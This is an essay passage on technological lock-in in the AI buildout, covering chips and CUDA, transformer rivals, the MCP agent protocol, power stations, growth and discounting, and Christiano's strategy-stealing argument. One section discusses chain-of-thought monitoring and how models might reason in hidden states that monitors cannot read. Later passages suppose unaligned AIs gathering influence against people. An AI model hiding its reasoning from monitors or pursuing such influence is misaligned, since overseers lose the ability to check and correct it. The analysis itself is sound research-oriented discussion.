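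A big market can move quickly away from a dominant supplier under pressure, as China's did. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* puts Nvidia's share there at 55 per cent in 2025, down from the 95 per cent Nvidia claimed before American sanctions. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million chips. American export controls and the Chinese government's instructions to data centres drove the change, so it is not evidence that customers would have switched by choice. The sales figures also leave out the performance customers lost and the software they had to rewrite.

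Nvidia's lead is large but not secure. Competition between chipmakers can end a dependence on CUDA without ending the hardware lottery, because Nvidia's main rivals also specialise in dense matrix multiplication. If Nvidia lost half its market to TPUs and Huawei's chips, an algorithm that runs badly on all of them would have the same disadvantage as before.

### The transformer and its rivals

Nearly all the leading language models whose designs are public use some form of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, compares each word or part of a word with every earlier one. This takes about half a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 words and about 5 billion for a text of 100,000. Earlier networks read one word at a time and needed far fewer steps, but each step had to wait for the previous one. A transformer can learn from all the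 words in a text at once, through large matrix multiplications. The transformer was a better design in several respects, and it also suited the chips researchers already had.

With attention, each new word takes more computation as the text gets longer. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but the summary can lose details that attention would find. The best-known one, Mamba, appeared in 2023, and its developers reworked it the following year so that most of its arithmetic became matrix multiplication, which made it faster on graphics chips. So even an alternative to the transformer had to be adapted to the hardware that transformers run on.

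Hybrids combine the two methods. In September 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, a model that used a running summary in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Its later Qwen 3.5 has the same mix. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Qwen 3.5 as one of ten designs from a two-month period.

Another Chinese company, MiniMax, moved in the opposite direction, using a hybrid for its M1 model in June 2025 and returning to full attention for M2 that October. Its engineers said that the more efficient methods had done worse on multi-step reasoning and that the software for running them was less mature. The first reason concerns the methods' merit, but the second is a textbook effect of increasing returns, since software matures when many people use it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

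Diffusion language models, a more unusual alternative, start with blank or scrambled text and fill in many words at once over several rounds. Most of them use a transformer to fill in the words, and working on many words at once suits graphics chips better than writing one at a time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) therefore seems to use the wrong example when it warns that developers may neglect text diffusion because chipmakers have optimised their hardware for transformers. If diffusion loses to word-by-word models, the likelier reasons are worse results or developers' years of practice with those models.

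Changing a model's design is fairly easy because models do not last. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the most popular model on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models, typically keeps its place for only a few months. None of the ten leading models of late 2025 had existed ten months earlier. A developer can change the design whenever it trains a new model from scratch, and customers may never notice because they still send text and get text back.

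Accumulated research favours the transformer. Each improvement to transformers makes the next project more likely to use one, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of clean and dirty technologies. But hybrid designs let developers keep most of that research and replace attention a few layers at a time. The transformer is much more likely to change gradually than to block the adoption of rival designs. The largest American laboratories do not publish their designs, so those designs may already have changed more than outsiders know.

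### Reasoning that people can read

Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A person or another model can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that the model intends harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe this as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The more than forty co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, acknowledge that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitoring.

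The alternative is for a model to reason in hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes internally. Researchers at Meta demonstrated a small version of this in 2024, with a model that fed its hidden state back into itself without first turning it into words. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 8,000 16-bit numbers could hold 128,000. A model might use only a small part of that capacity, but developers have an obvious reason to try this approach.

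Current hardware somewhat favors models that reason in readable text. When a model trains on written text, the chip can process all the words at once. If each step depends on the hidden state from the step before, the chip must process the steps in order, which makes training slower. This advantage depends on technical details, and a clever method could remove it.

Increasing returns otherwise do little to favour readable reasoning. Monitoring tools improve as more laboratories use them, but a laboratory could switch to hidden reasoning without anybody else switching, because its customers would still get answers in ordinary language.

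Going back to readable reasoning could be harder. Suppose two laboratories each earn 10 a year while both use readable reasoning. If one changes to hidden reasoning, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. If both change, each earns 8 because accidents become more common. Both would then gain by going back together, but a laboratory that went back alone would earn only 5. This is lock-in as economists define it, but it comes from competition and does not require increasing returns. The 101 firms in the earlier example would all have stayed with the better technology once they had moved to it, but the laboratories would need an enforced agreement, because each could still raise its earnings from 10 to 12 by changing to hidden reasoning again.

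Monitoring can also fail while models still write down their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without a written chain of thought, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: the text omits relevant information, the text includes it in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or the text is clear but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. Omission is the most serious because even a better monitor cannot recover information that is missing from the text.

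The researchers then trained models to write more informative reasoning. This helped both when a model's reasoning had become less useful to a monitor and when it had not. So a loss of readability may be reversible, at least while a model still reasons in text. The researchers have not established whether the improvement lasts through further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

### How agents connect to other software

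An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a company's database. Without a common standard, each kind of agent needs its own connection to each tool, so 10 kinds of agent and 1,000 tools require 10,000 connections. If everybody uses the same standard, each kind of agent and each tool needs only one implementation of it, for a total of 1,010.

Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft soon followed. In December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which are programs that make tools available through the protocol. MCP's main software kits had 97 million downloads a month. Automated systems account for many such downloads, so these figures are better evidence of fast adoption than of how much work passes through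 MCP.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, has the clearest network effect in the AI buildout. Each new tool that supports it makes it more useful to agents, and each new agent makes it more useful to tool owners. Because it is a standard and not a piece of equipment, it also does not wear out.

For now, though, MCP would be fairly easy to replace. A tool's owner can usually support a second standard by writing a short program around the existing tool, and agents can use many tools through interfaces that already existed for programmers. The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting to it. Its designers added one in March 2025, when few servers needed updating. A similar omission would be much harder to correct after banks, hospitals and governments had built their systems around the protocol.

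In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation sits under the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software. The transfer makes it harder for one company to change the rules in its own favour, but it also means that no owner can charge users for the benefits of a better protocol. The same problem left nobody to pay for a single electrical frequency in Japan. The foundation can help by organising a change, and MCP has from the start let the two ends of a connection agree on which version to use, so new versions can spread gradually unless they are too different to work with old software.

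### Power stations and sites

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Renewables will meet nearly half of the growth in data centres' electricity use between 2024 and 2030, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, and gas and coal together will meet more than 40 per cent.

Gas-fired power stations are the most likely of these to outlast the reasons for building them. They commonly run for thirty years or more, so one that starts up in 2030 could still be burning gas in 2060. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* reports that orders for new gas-fired stations reached 130 gigawatts worldwide in 2025, the most for 25 years, and that American demand was a major factor. Many of these stations will supply other customers as well as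 data centres.

Some American developers plan to build gas-fired power plants next to their data centres because connections to the grid are slow. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 47 gigawatts of such projects, but satellite images indicate that only about a fifth of them have started clearing land or building. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts might be powering data centres by 2030. A data centre's demand can swing by more than half within a second, and a plant without a grid connection needs spare capacity, so a site that uses 100 megawatts has to build 130 to 170. Most developers would prefer a grid connection, and some of these plants may end up as backup once their data centres get one.

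Gas power stations are expensive and durable, but they meet only one of David's conditions well. A chip runs equally well on electricity from gas, sunlight or uranium, so an owner can replace the power station without changing the data centre. Puffert would call this lock-in trivial. It ends when the gas power station wears out, or sooner if the total cost of a new solar plant with batteries falls below the cost of running the gas power station. The lenders and regulators around a power station, which Unruh includes in carbon lock-in, would make closure slower than this cost comparison implies.

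Other power sources are still options for data centres. According to IEA figures reported by Enlit, which runs energy conferences, data-centre operators have made conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. The projects may not meet the conditions, so these agreements are weak evidence of what developers will build.

A site may stay in use longer than what is built on it, because its power lines, pipelines, cooling water and planning permission also make it attractive for the next data centre. People similarly stayed in portage towns after the boats had gone. Data centres are also moving to high-voltage direct current, partly because a rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could by 2027 draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. If everybody adopts the same voltage and plug for these racks, that standard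 could outlast them, as Edison's 110 volts outlasted his lamps, though a slightly inconvenient voltage would probably do little harm.

### Why switching suppliers is easy

The market for AI models looks very different from a market with lock-in. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025.

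Most firms that used several models still did more than 90 per cent of their work with one of them, which suggests they were trying out the others. These figures count models, not suppliers, so a firm that used two Anthropic models would count as using several. When Anthropic released a new model in its Sonnet series, most of the new model's customers on OpenRouter came from earlier Sonnet models. OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch easily, but Demirer and colleagues confirmed many of their findings with data from Microsoft's cloud service.

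Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet their share of use on OpenRouter stayed below 30 per cent. The data don't show whether customers have good reasons to pay more, such as abilities that the tests miss, or stay with closed models because switching is troublesome.

Followers are close behind the leaders. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, and it estimates a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so the smaller figures are probably too low for some kinds of work.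 Even ten months is a short lead compared with the nearly two years that Sony had with Betamax, which still lost.

All this is strong evidence that no developer of models has locked in its customers. It is much weaker evidence against lock-in to the technology the developers share, because most of the followers also train transformers on chips for dense matrix multiplication. Customers can switch so easily partly because every model takes in and returns text, and OpenRouter lets them send requests to all of the models in one format. A model that worked very differently might not fit that format, which could make it harder to sell than another transformer.

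### Which layer would be hardest to change?

Chips appear twice in this ranking because it is much easier to leave Nvidia than to leave dense matrix multiplication.

| Hardest first | Who would have to move | How long today's version lasts | Main basis for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for dense matrices, and algorithms that suit them | Chipmakers, programmers and researchers together | Each chip lasts several years, but the approach has no end date | Judgement |
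| Power stations and sites | Each owner separately | Decades | Data on construction, judgement on closure |
| Nvidia's chips and CUDA | A few large buyers and their programmers | New purchases outweigh the old stock within about a year | Data |
| Agent interfaces | Developers of agents and owners of tools | No natural end | Judgement |
| The transformer | Each developer separately | Months for each model | Data on turnover, judgement on design |
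| Readable reasoning | Each developer separately | Months for each model | Judgement |

The data support one part of this order fairly well, namely that companies replace models faster than chips, and chips faster than power stations. They are much less useful for judging how hard it is to get many parties to switch together, which matters more for lock-in.

Dense matrix multiplication, in the top place, is the least certain case. It may dominate because it is the best way to build AI, in which case nobody loses by staying with it. To find out, somebody would have to develop a different kind of algorithm and a chip for it together, then pay for several generations of both. Hooker thought this would need sustained public as well as private money, and that hardware made from new materials could take 10 to 20 years to develop.

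Power stations rank second because their owners do not have to replace them all at once. They would rank first if the ranking were based on the cost of doing so. Agent interfaces could rise the furthest, because more tools are coming to depend on them and each one makes a protocol harder to replace. Readable reasoning ranks last because any laboratory can abandon it without the others. If the laboratories did abandon it and hidden reasoning made their models more capable, a return to readable reasoning would rank much higher.

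## Does faster growth make a technical choice harder to reverse?

Faster growth makes a technical choice harder to reverse if new equipment has to fit the old, and easier if it doesn't. A country that doubles its stock of machines every year soon has so many that the first ones are a small share of the total, and it can easily afford to scrap them. But if every new machine has to connect to the existing ones, rapid growth only spreads the first design faster. The AI buildout includes both kinds of equipment. An owner can replace a power station independently, but changing how chips and algorithms fit together takes more than one party.

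### Committing before the evidence arrives

The British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow".

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his work. He also explained that long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure make a technology hard to correct. He compared technologies by their "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, and studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

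The rate of growth determines how much people build before they learn of a mistake. Suppose a design has a flaw that takes five years to appear. If the stock of equipment grows by 3 per cent a year, it will be 16 per cent larger by then. If it doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large, and if it doubles every six months, 1,024 times.

However, some flaws depend more on scale than on time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and scale it up. A fast buildout would therefore reveal network congestion sooner than a slow one would. It would help much less with revealing corrosion, which takes years to appear however many machines there are.

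Fast growth also leaves less time to try alternatives. Suppose the leading technology gets 20 per cent cheaper each time the total amount ever produced doubles, and a rival needs two years of testing. If that total doubles every ten years, the leader's cost falls by about 4 per cent during the test. If it doubles every six months, the leader's cost falls by 59 per cent, and a rival that started out 30 per cent cheaper would end up 71 per cent more expensive if its own cost stayed the same.

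AI may shorten the tests too, for example through better simulations. If testing speeds up as much as growth does, the rival is at no greater disadvantage than before. Testing seems more likely to speed up that much for software than for anything that depends on how metal ages or how patients fare over ten years.

Collingridge thought that competition made technical choices harder to reverse. Once everybody expects one technology to dominate, firms and countries compete to improve it and stop exploring others. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners assume high growth in demand because a shortage seems worse than a surplus, so they build more of the kind of power station they already have. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, and the planners' forecast appears correct. Companies that build data centres ahead of demand and cut prices to fill them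 could create a similar circle.

### An illustration with ten doublings

An invented example shows what growth does to the cost of changing course. The first unit of a technology costs 1, and the unit cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. Nothing wears out. A challenger also starts at 1 and learns at the same rate, and from now on all new investment goes to it, so the leader's unit cost stays where it is. If the leader has produced N units, the challenger needs N units to match its cost. The excess that somebody has to pay along the way is

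(1 + 2^−0.322 + 3^−0.322 + … + N^−0.322) − N × N^−0.322.

The exponent is −0.322 because 2^−0.322 = 0.8.

| Doublings so far | First unit's share of the stock | Leader's unit cost | Challenger's excess cost | Excess as a share of the cost of the leader's next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.33 | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.11 | 51 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 5,700 | 54% |

After ten doublings, the leader's stock is 1,024 units. The challenger's first 1,024 units would cost 161 in total, which is 51 more than the 110 that the same number would cost at the leader's current price. Doubling the leader's stock once more would cost 97.

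The excess cost grows more than a hundredfold between the tenth and twentieth doublings, but it hardly changes as a share of what people are about to spend anyway. A coordinated society can therefore afford the change about as easily after twenty doublings as after ten, however quickly they happen. But a firm with 1 per cent of the market spends only about 1 on its share of the next doubling, so an excess of 51 is more than fifty times its budget. The firm would also have to share the benefit with any competitor that copied the improved design.

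The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If they fell by only 5 per cent per doubling, the excess after ten doublings would be about 8 per cent of the cost of the next doubling. Since the challenger's costs fall no faster than the leader's, a society would pay for the change only if the challenger had some other advantage, such as fewer accidents.

These sums cover only new equipment. If the two designs can work side by side, nobody has to replace the old stock. Its share of the total falls to a half after the total doubles once and to an eighth after three doublings. Three doublings take seventy years at 3 per cent growth, but three years if the stock doubles annually. This is the best argument that faster growth makes choices easier to reverse.

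Growth does not make an early technical choice easier to reverse if new equipment has to fit the old. After ten doublings, the first unit is only 0.1 per cent of the stock, but the other 1,023 units follow its design and also have to be converted. Australia's railways had this problem, and the estimated cost of converting them to a single gauge grew far faster than the country's wealth.

### How much of the switching can AI do?

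AI-driven growth differs from earlier growth because AI can do some of the work of switching from one technology to another. In July 2026 Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the company's trial of chips from AMD, a rival of Nvidia. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), one engineer connected a rack of AMD chips to Anthropic's model Claude, told it to get the machine running and left for the weekend. The performance of Anthropic's leading model on the rack kept rising until the engineer returned. Anthropic declined AMD's offer of engineering help.

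Anthropic said in November that Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to onboard AMD's MI355X chip, a job that could previously take up to 12 months (Downing 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The AI wrote almost all of the kernels, the low-level routines that tie a model to a particular chip. This is strong evidence that AI can remove most of the rewriting that kept companies on Nvidia's CUDA software. But the three-day figure covers only one model and only prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input, and 12 months is the top of the range for the old method.

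AI has also sped up changes to ordinary business software. Airbnb said in 2025 that it had moved about 3,500 test files to a new testing library in six weeks, after expecting the job to take a year and a half of engineering work. Its automated system converted 75 per cent of the files within four hours and 97 per cent after four more days of adjustments, and engineers finished the rest, starting from its failed attempts. Test files suit this method because anyone can run them to see whether they still work. An old payroll system may have no such check, and its users may rely on quirks that nobody wrote down, so Airbnb's experience is a poor guide to how quickly AI could replace such a system.

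*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes what was still holding AMD back in July. Each AI agent needs chips to test its code on, and one engineer may run dozens of agents. AMD's programmers had less than a tenth of the stable test capacity that Nvidia's had. AMD's next chip also uses a different instruction set from its last one, so it needs new kernels and new tests, whereas Nvidia's next chip is much like its predecessor. AMD missed its own July target for automated nightly tests of the new chip. Even so, Shan and colleagues, who once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia, now give it a great chance if it can fix its test capacity and production problems.

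AI agents may therefore weaken one source of increasing returns, the number of programmers who know CUDA, and strengthen another, the number of chips a company has for testing. Nvidia leads in both. AMD is also trying to help its customers' programmers. *AMD launches ROCm.ai to accelerate agentic AI development* (Chen, 2026) reports that AMD has built AI coding assistants into its development platform.

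Large orders for AMD's chips are weaker evidence that cheap porting leads customers to switch, because AMD also pays them to do so. Shan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Meta could get back close to 105 per cent of their spending on the chips in AMD shares if they buy enough and the share price reaches $600. Liebowitz and Margolis would predict that a technology's owner would subsidise early users in this way.

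These customers have not left Nvidia either. Insider Monkey's *Anthropic Bet Tens of Billions on AMD* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic will spend $45 billion over six years to rent computing capacity with Nvidia's chips, a deal it made a month after its agreement with AMD. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta uses Nvidia's chips, AMD's and its own, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. Software that runs on several kinds of chip gives a company a choice each time it buys, but its existing orders still stand. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's contracts for chips at $800 billion.

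AI mainly lowers each user's cost of switching, by rewriting code and sparing people retraining. Gallaher and Rowe expected staff training to be most of the cost of moving to IPv6, and AI agents could presumably now do much of the work that staff had to learn. But a network that moved to IPv6 for free would still have to run IPv4 until everyone else had moved.

Agreement is harder to automate. AI agents could work out who would gain and lose from a joint move, draft the terms and check that everyone keeps to them, but they could not have made the owners of Britain's coal wagons give up their right to compensation. Physical equipment is a separate obstacle, because software cannot convert a gas-fired power station into a solar farm.

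Cheap ways to connect incompatible systems may even help old ones survive, as rotary converters did for direct current in Manhattan. If agents can make any two programs work together, people have little reason to replace the worse one. Connecting them may be the cheapest choice each time, but it adds to the ongoing cost of repairs that David wanted economists to count.

### Forecasts of an industrial explosion

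Robots might one day do for physical plant what AI agents do for code. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the Oxford research institute Forethought expect an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves without human labour, and finally machines assemble products with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

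At present, factories can make more machines but not more workers, so a shortage of labour eventually slows growth. If robots could build robots, each round of production would enlarge the workforce for the next. The economy could then double as fast as its machines could copy themselves. The online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* includes the argument that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days. This is good evidence that very fast copying is physically possible, but poor evidence about factories, because a fly finds nearly everything it needs in a piece of fruit, while a chip factory needs highly purified materials and thousands of different parts.

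Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, and there are good reasons to doubt that growth could become so fast. The forecasts rely on feedback loops, in which AI improves the things that produce more AI. For software, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Past data suggest a good chance that it does, but it may not, and even if it does, the loop would slow down when it reached some other limit.

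In manufacturing, that limit may be whichever part is hardest to make. A company with twice as many chips but no more working racks cannot run twice as many models. Claude got AMD's older chips running over a weekend, but Shan and colleagues report that AMD was struggling to produce its new racks in quantity, partly because the connections inside them were unreliable.

Natural resources set a firmer limit on growth. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts. If energy use doubled every week, it would exceed all of that sunlight in a little over three months. Weekly doubling could not last long on Earth, but it could last the ten weeks needed for the ten doublings in the illustration. Even annual doubling could spread a flawed design widely before anyone noticed the flaw.

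The faster industry grows, the less time it needs to replace one technology with another, but the more a country risks by making the change alone. If factories can double the stock of equipment in a year, they could instead spend that year replacing all of it with a better design, giving up a year's growth. A society that acted together might well accept this, but a country with a rival might not, because if the rival kept growing, it would be twice as large by the end of the year.

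Explosive growth could also exhaust the supply of new inventions that normally displace old technologies, as the DVD displaced VHS. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which is mainly about values, argues that AI could compress many technological developments into a few years or decades. Society might eventually reach "technological maturity", having discovered essentially everything it could, and new inventions would then stop disrupting old arrangements. People would already know the alternatives to a bad design, but the cost of switching everyone together could still keep it in use.

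## What would later generations lose?

Later generations will lose little if they can use the wealth they inherit for purposes that nobody has chosen yet. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls wealth and power of this kind "flexible influence". In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers whether people could acquire as much of it as an unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims people do not share.

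The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people, with AI that does what they want, has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, if the second player had a guaranteed way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same plan, since an extra mark never hurts. The second player therefore cannot have a guaranteed way to win.

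In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian copies everything the AI does to gather resources, and they differ only at the end, when the AI makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes happiness. If such copying works, people don't have to agree on their ultimate aims before the competition for resources begins.

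*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* recommends something similar for whole societies, which is to aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It compares such a society to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

### When resources suit only some purposes

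Technical lock-in would break the strategy-stealing assumption if people gathered resources in a form that served some goals but was hard to use for others. An AI whose goals are already settled can build whatever serves them. People who copy it may end up with equipment that serves the AI's goals and not their own. They could build general-purpose equipment instead, but their resources may then grow more slowly.

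Suppose specialised equipment doubles every year, while general-purpose equipment grows by 90 per cent. After ten years, one unit of specialised equipment has become 1,024 units, and one unit of general-purpose equipment has become 613. People who want to keep their options open should therefore build specialised equipment, as the AI does, if they can later convert it for less than 40 per cent of its value. Otherwise they should build general-purpose equipment, which leaves them with 60 per cent as much as the AI after ten years and 36 per cent after twenty.

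The real gap may well be smaller. Anything that grows for a long time needs electricity, computing and machine tools, which are useful for almost every purpose, so even an AI that wanted paperclips would probably build its paperclip factories last. The rules for how parts fit together are a bigger concern, because they spread as soon as growth begins.

Carlsmith worries about "locusts", his term for competitors that want growth for its own sake. They might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. Nobody who wanted to use those resources later would copy this strategy, and the locusts would have no reason to agree to stop. This is an extreme case, but ordinary companies can also gain an advantage by ignoring what later owners might want.

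In the comments on Christiano's essay, the writer Wei Dai pointed out that gathering flexible influence is a good plan only if people can later use it to get most of what they really want. He also saw a conflict between making an AI respect its user's wishes and making it compete well over the long term, because users make mistakes and may not understand a complex strategy well enough to ask for it.

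Christiano replied that he had in mind a broader wish than starting a car company. A user might tell the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai objected that Christiano's earlier work had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano answered that those examples concerned one step in training, and that the AI people finally used would know as much as unaligned AIs about which resources are helpful.

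Even if Christiano is right about what such an AI could do, Dai's objection matters for technical choices. An AI told to acquire flexible influence would consider what it might cost to convert a data centre later. But companies are much more likely to tell an AI to open one as cheaply as possible by next spring, and that AI would have little reason to consider conversion costs.

### The cost of conversion as a share of wealth

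A simple way to measure the loss is to divide the cost of converting inherited wealth to a new use, C, by the total wealth, W. If people inherit 1,000 and have to spend 50 on conversion, they lose C/W = 5 per cent. If they can act together, 5 per cent is the most they lose, because they can also choose not to convert. If conversion would be worth only 30 to them, they won't do it, and they lose 3 per cent.

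By this measure, the best-known cases are small. Japan's power suppliers would have to spend 10 trillion yen to adopt a single frequency, which was about 2 per cent of the country's annual output at the time and a much smaller share of its total wealth. Converting Spain's railways would cost $5 billion, less than 1 per cent of a year's output.

Growth shrinks this share unless new equipment has to fit the old, in which case C may grow as fast as W.

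Some futurists expect that at technological maturity people will be able to reshape the world however they like, which would make conversion almost effortless. Carlsmith describes this as the world becoming "clay at your hands", and he doubts the idea.

### When the loss is larger

If nobody can organise the conversion, people lose all the benefits it would have brought. Suppose they have wealth of 1,000, and the conversion would cost 50 and be worth 200. They lose 50, or 5 per cent of their wealth, if they can act together, but 200, or 20 per cent, if they can't, however easily they could have afforded the change.

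Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. For example, suppose two countries adopt different reactor designs, one of which will probably need expensive repairs. Both may gladly agree to share the bill before they know which design it is. Once they know, the country that avoided the repairs has no reason to agree. Putting off every binding commitment would therefore rule out some agreements that make later changes easier.

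The measure also understates the loss once nobody knows about the alternative. If the last engineers who understood a rival design retire without successors, C has to include the research needed to recover what they knew. Users who have never heard of the better design would not know that they were losing 200, or how much to spend on looking for it.

People who benefit from the present system may be able to block a change, as the owners of Britain's coal wagons did by insisting on compensation. In the example, an owner with a veto could demand almost 150 for agreeing to a conversion that costs 50 and is worth 200 to everybody else. The others would then gain almost nothing, but the country as a whole would still lose only the 50 spent on the conversion. If the owner holds out for more than 150, the conversion doesn't happen and the country loses the full 200.

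### How discounting hides the loss

Economists usually count a later cost for less than the same cost today, a practice called discounting. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a cost of 1 next year counts as 1/1.03 now. A cost of 1 a year for ever, starting in a hundred years, counts as

(1/r) ÷ (1 + r)^100,

where r is the discount rate.

| Discount rate | What the cost counts as today |
|---|---|
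| 2% | 6.9 |
| 3% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 0.15 |
| 7% | 0.016 |

The American government has recently used rates at both ends of this range. In 2023 it lowered the central rate in its guidance for agencies from 3 to 2 per cent and stopped recommending a separate 7 per cent rate based on the return to capital (*Circular A-4*, 2025). The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) argued that the old rates had led agencies to undervalue investments and regulations with long-term benefits.

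The government withdrew the new guidance in January 2025, according to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026). OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, now uses a 7 per cent discount rate to account for regulatory costs and savings under a recent executive order. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* argues that this favours neither side, since either costs or savings may come first. That is reasonable for a mixture of regulations, but technological lock-in nearly always brings the savings first and the costs later. A permanent burden that starts in a century counts for about 420 times as much at 2 per cent as at 7 per cent.

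Suppose companies can save 2 today by choosing a design that will cost people 1 a year for ever, starting in a century. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the design passes an economist's efficiency test, because the future costs are worth about 1.7 today. Somebody could invest 1.7 of the savings at 3 per cent, which would grow to about 33 in a hundred years and then pay out 1 a year for ever. Later people would lose nothing, and the companies would still be ahead. But the test doesn't require anyone to set up the fund, and if the companies spend the savings, later people bear the cost.

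The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) traces the debate over discounting to the British philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey. In 1928 he called it "ethically indefensible" to count people's well-being for less because they live later. In 1974 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal studied a simple economy that relies on a resource that can run out. They found that if a planner discounts later well-being, the best plan by that standard lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run, leaving later people destitute. Robert Solow found that consumption could rise indefinitely if the planner did not discount.

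Ramsey's objection does not settle the matter, because economists have a second reason to discount: later people will probably be richer. The usual formula, which Hilary Greaves surveys in *Discounting for climate change*, combines the two reasons:

r = δ + η × g.

Here δ is the discount on well-being that Ramsey rejected, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ is 1 per cent, η is 1 and g is 2 per cent, the discount rate is 3 per cent. People would be about seven times as rich in a century, so the same loss would matter about a seventh as much to them as to us.

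This is a good reply if the later cost is a fixed sum. If AI makes people hundreds of times richer, they will hardly notice the cost of replacing a few old power stations. The reply is much weaker if the cost grows with the economy, as it can when everything new has to fit an old design. Suppose the cost starts in a hundred years and the discount rate is 3 per cent. A fixed cost of 1 a year then has a present value of about 1.7. If the cost would be 1 a year in an economy of today's size but grows with the economy at 2 per cent a year, its present value is about 38. If η is 1, losing 5 per cent of consumption reduces a rich person's well-being by as much as a poor person's.

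*Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change* argues that the growth-based case for discounting does not apply to the most important long-term costs of climate change. Greaves points to two simplifications that help explain how the standard approach can go wrong. It assumes everyone alive at a given time consumes the same amount, and it combines all goods into a single measure of consumption. A high world average would do little to help a poor region with polluted water, and more electronic goods might not make up for the loss of clean water.

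Discounting could also reduce people's share of future resources. Christiano suggested that if unaligned AIs cared more about the long term than people do, they might gain a one-time advantage in influencing it. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Someone who discounts the future heavily will sacrifice less now to keep options open, and may regret it later.

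### Entrenched values are a different problem

Technical lock-in leaves people with the wrong equipment for their aims, while entrenched values determine the aims of the most powerful people or AIs.

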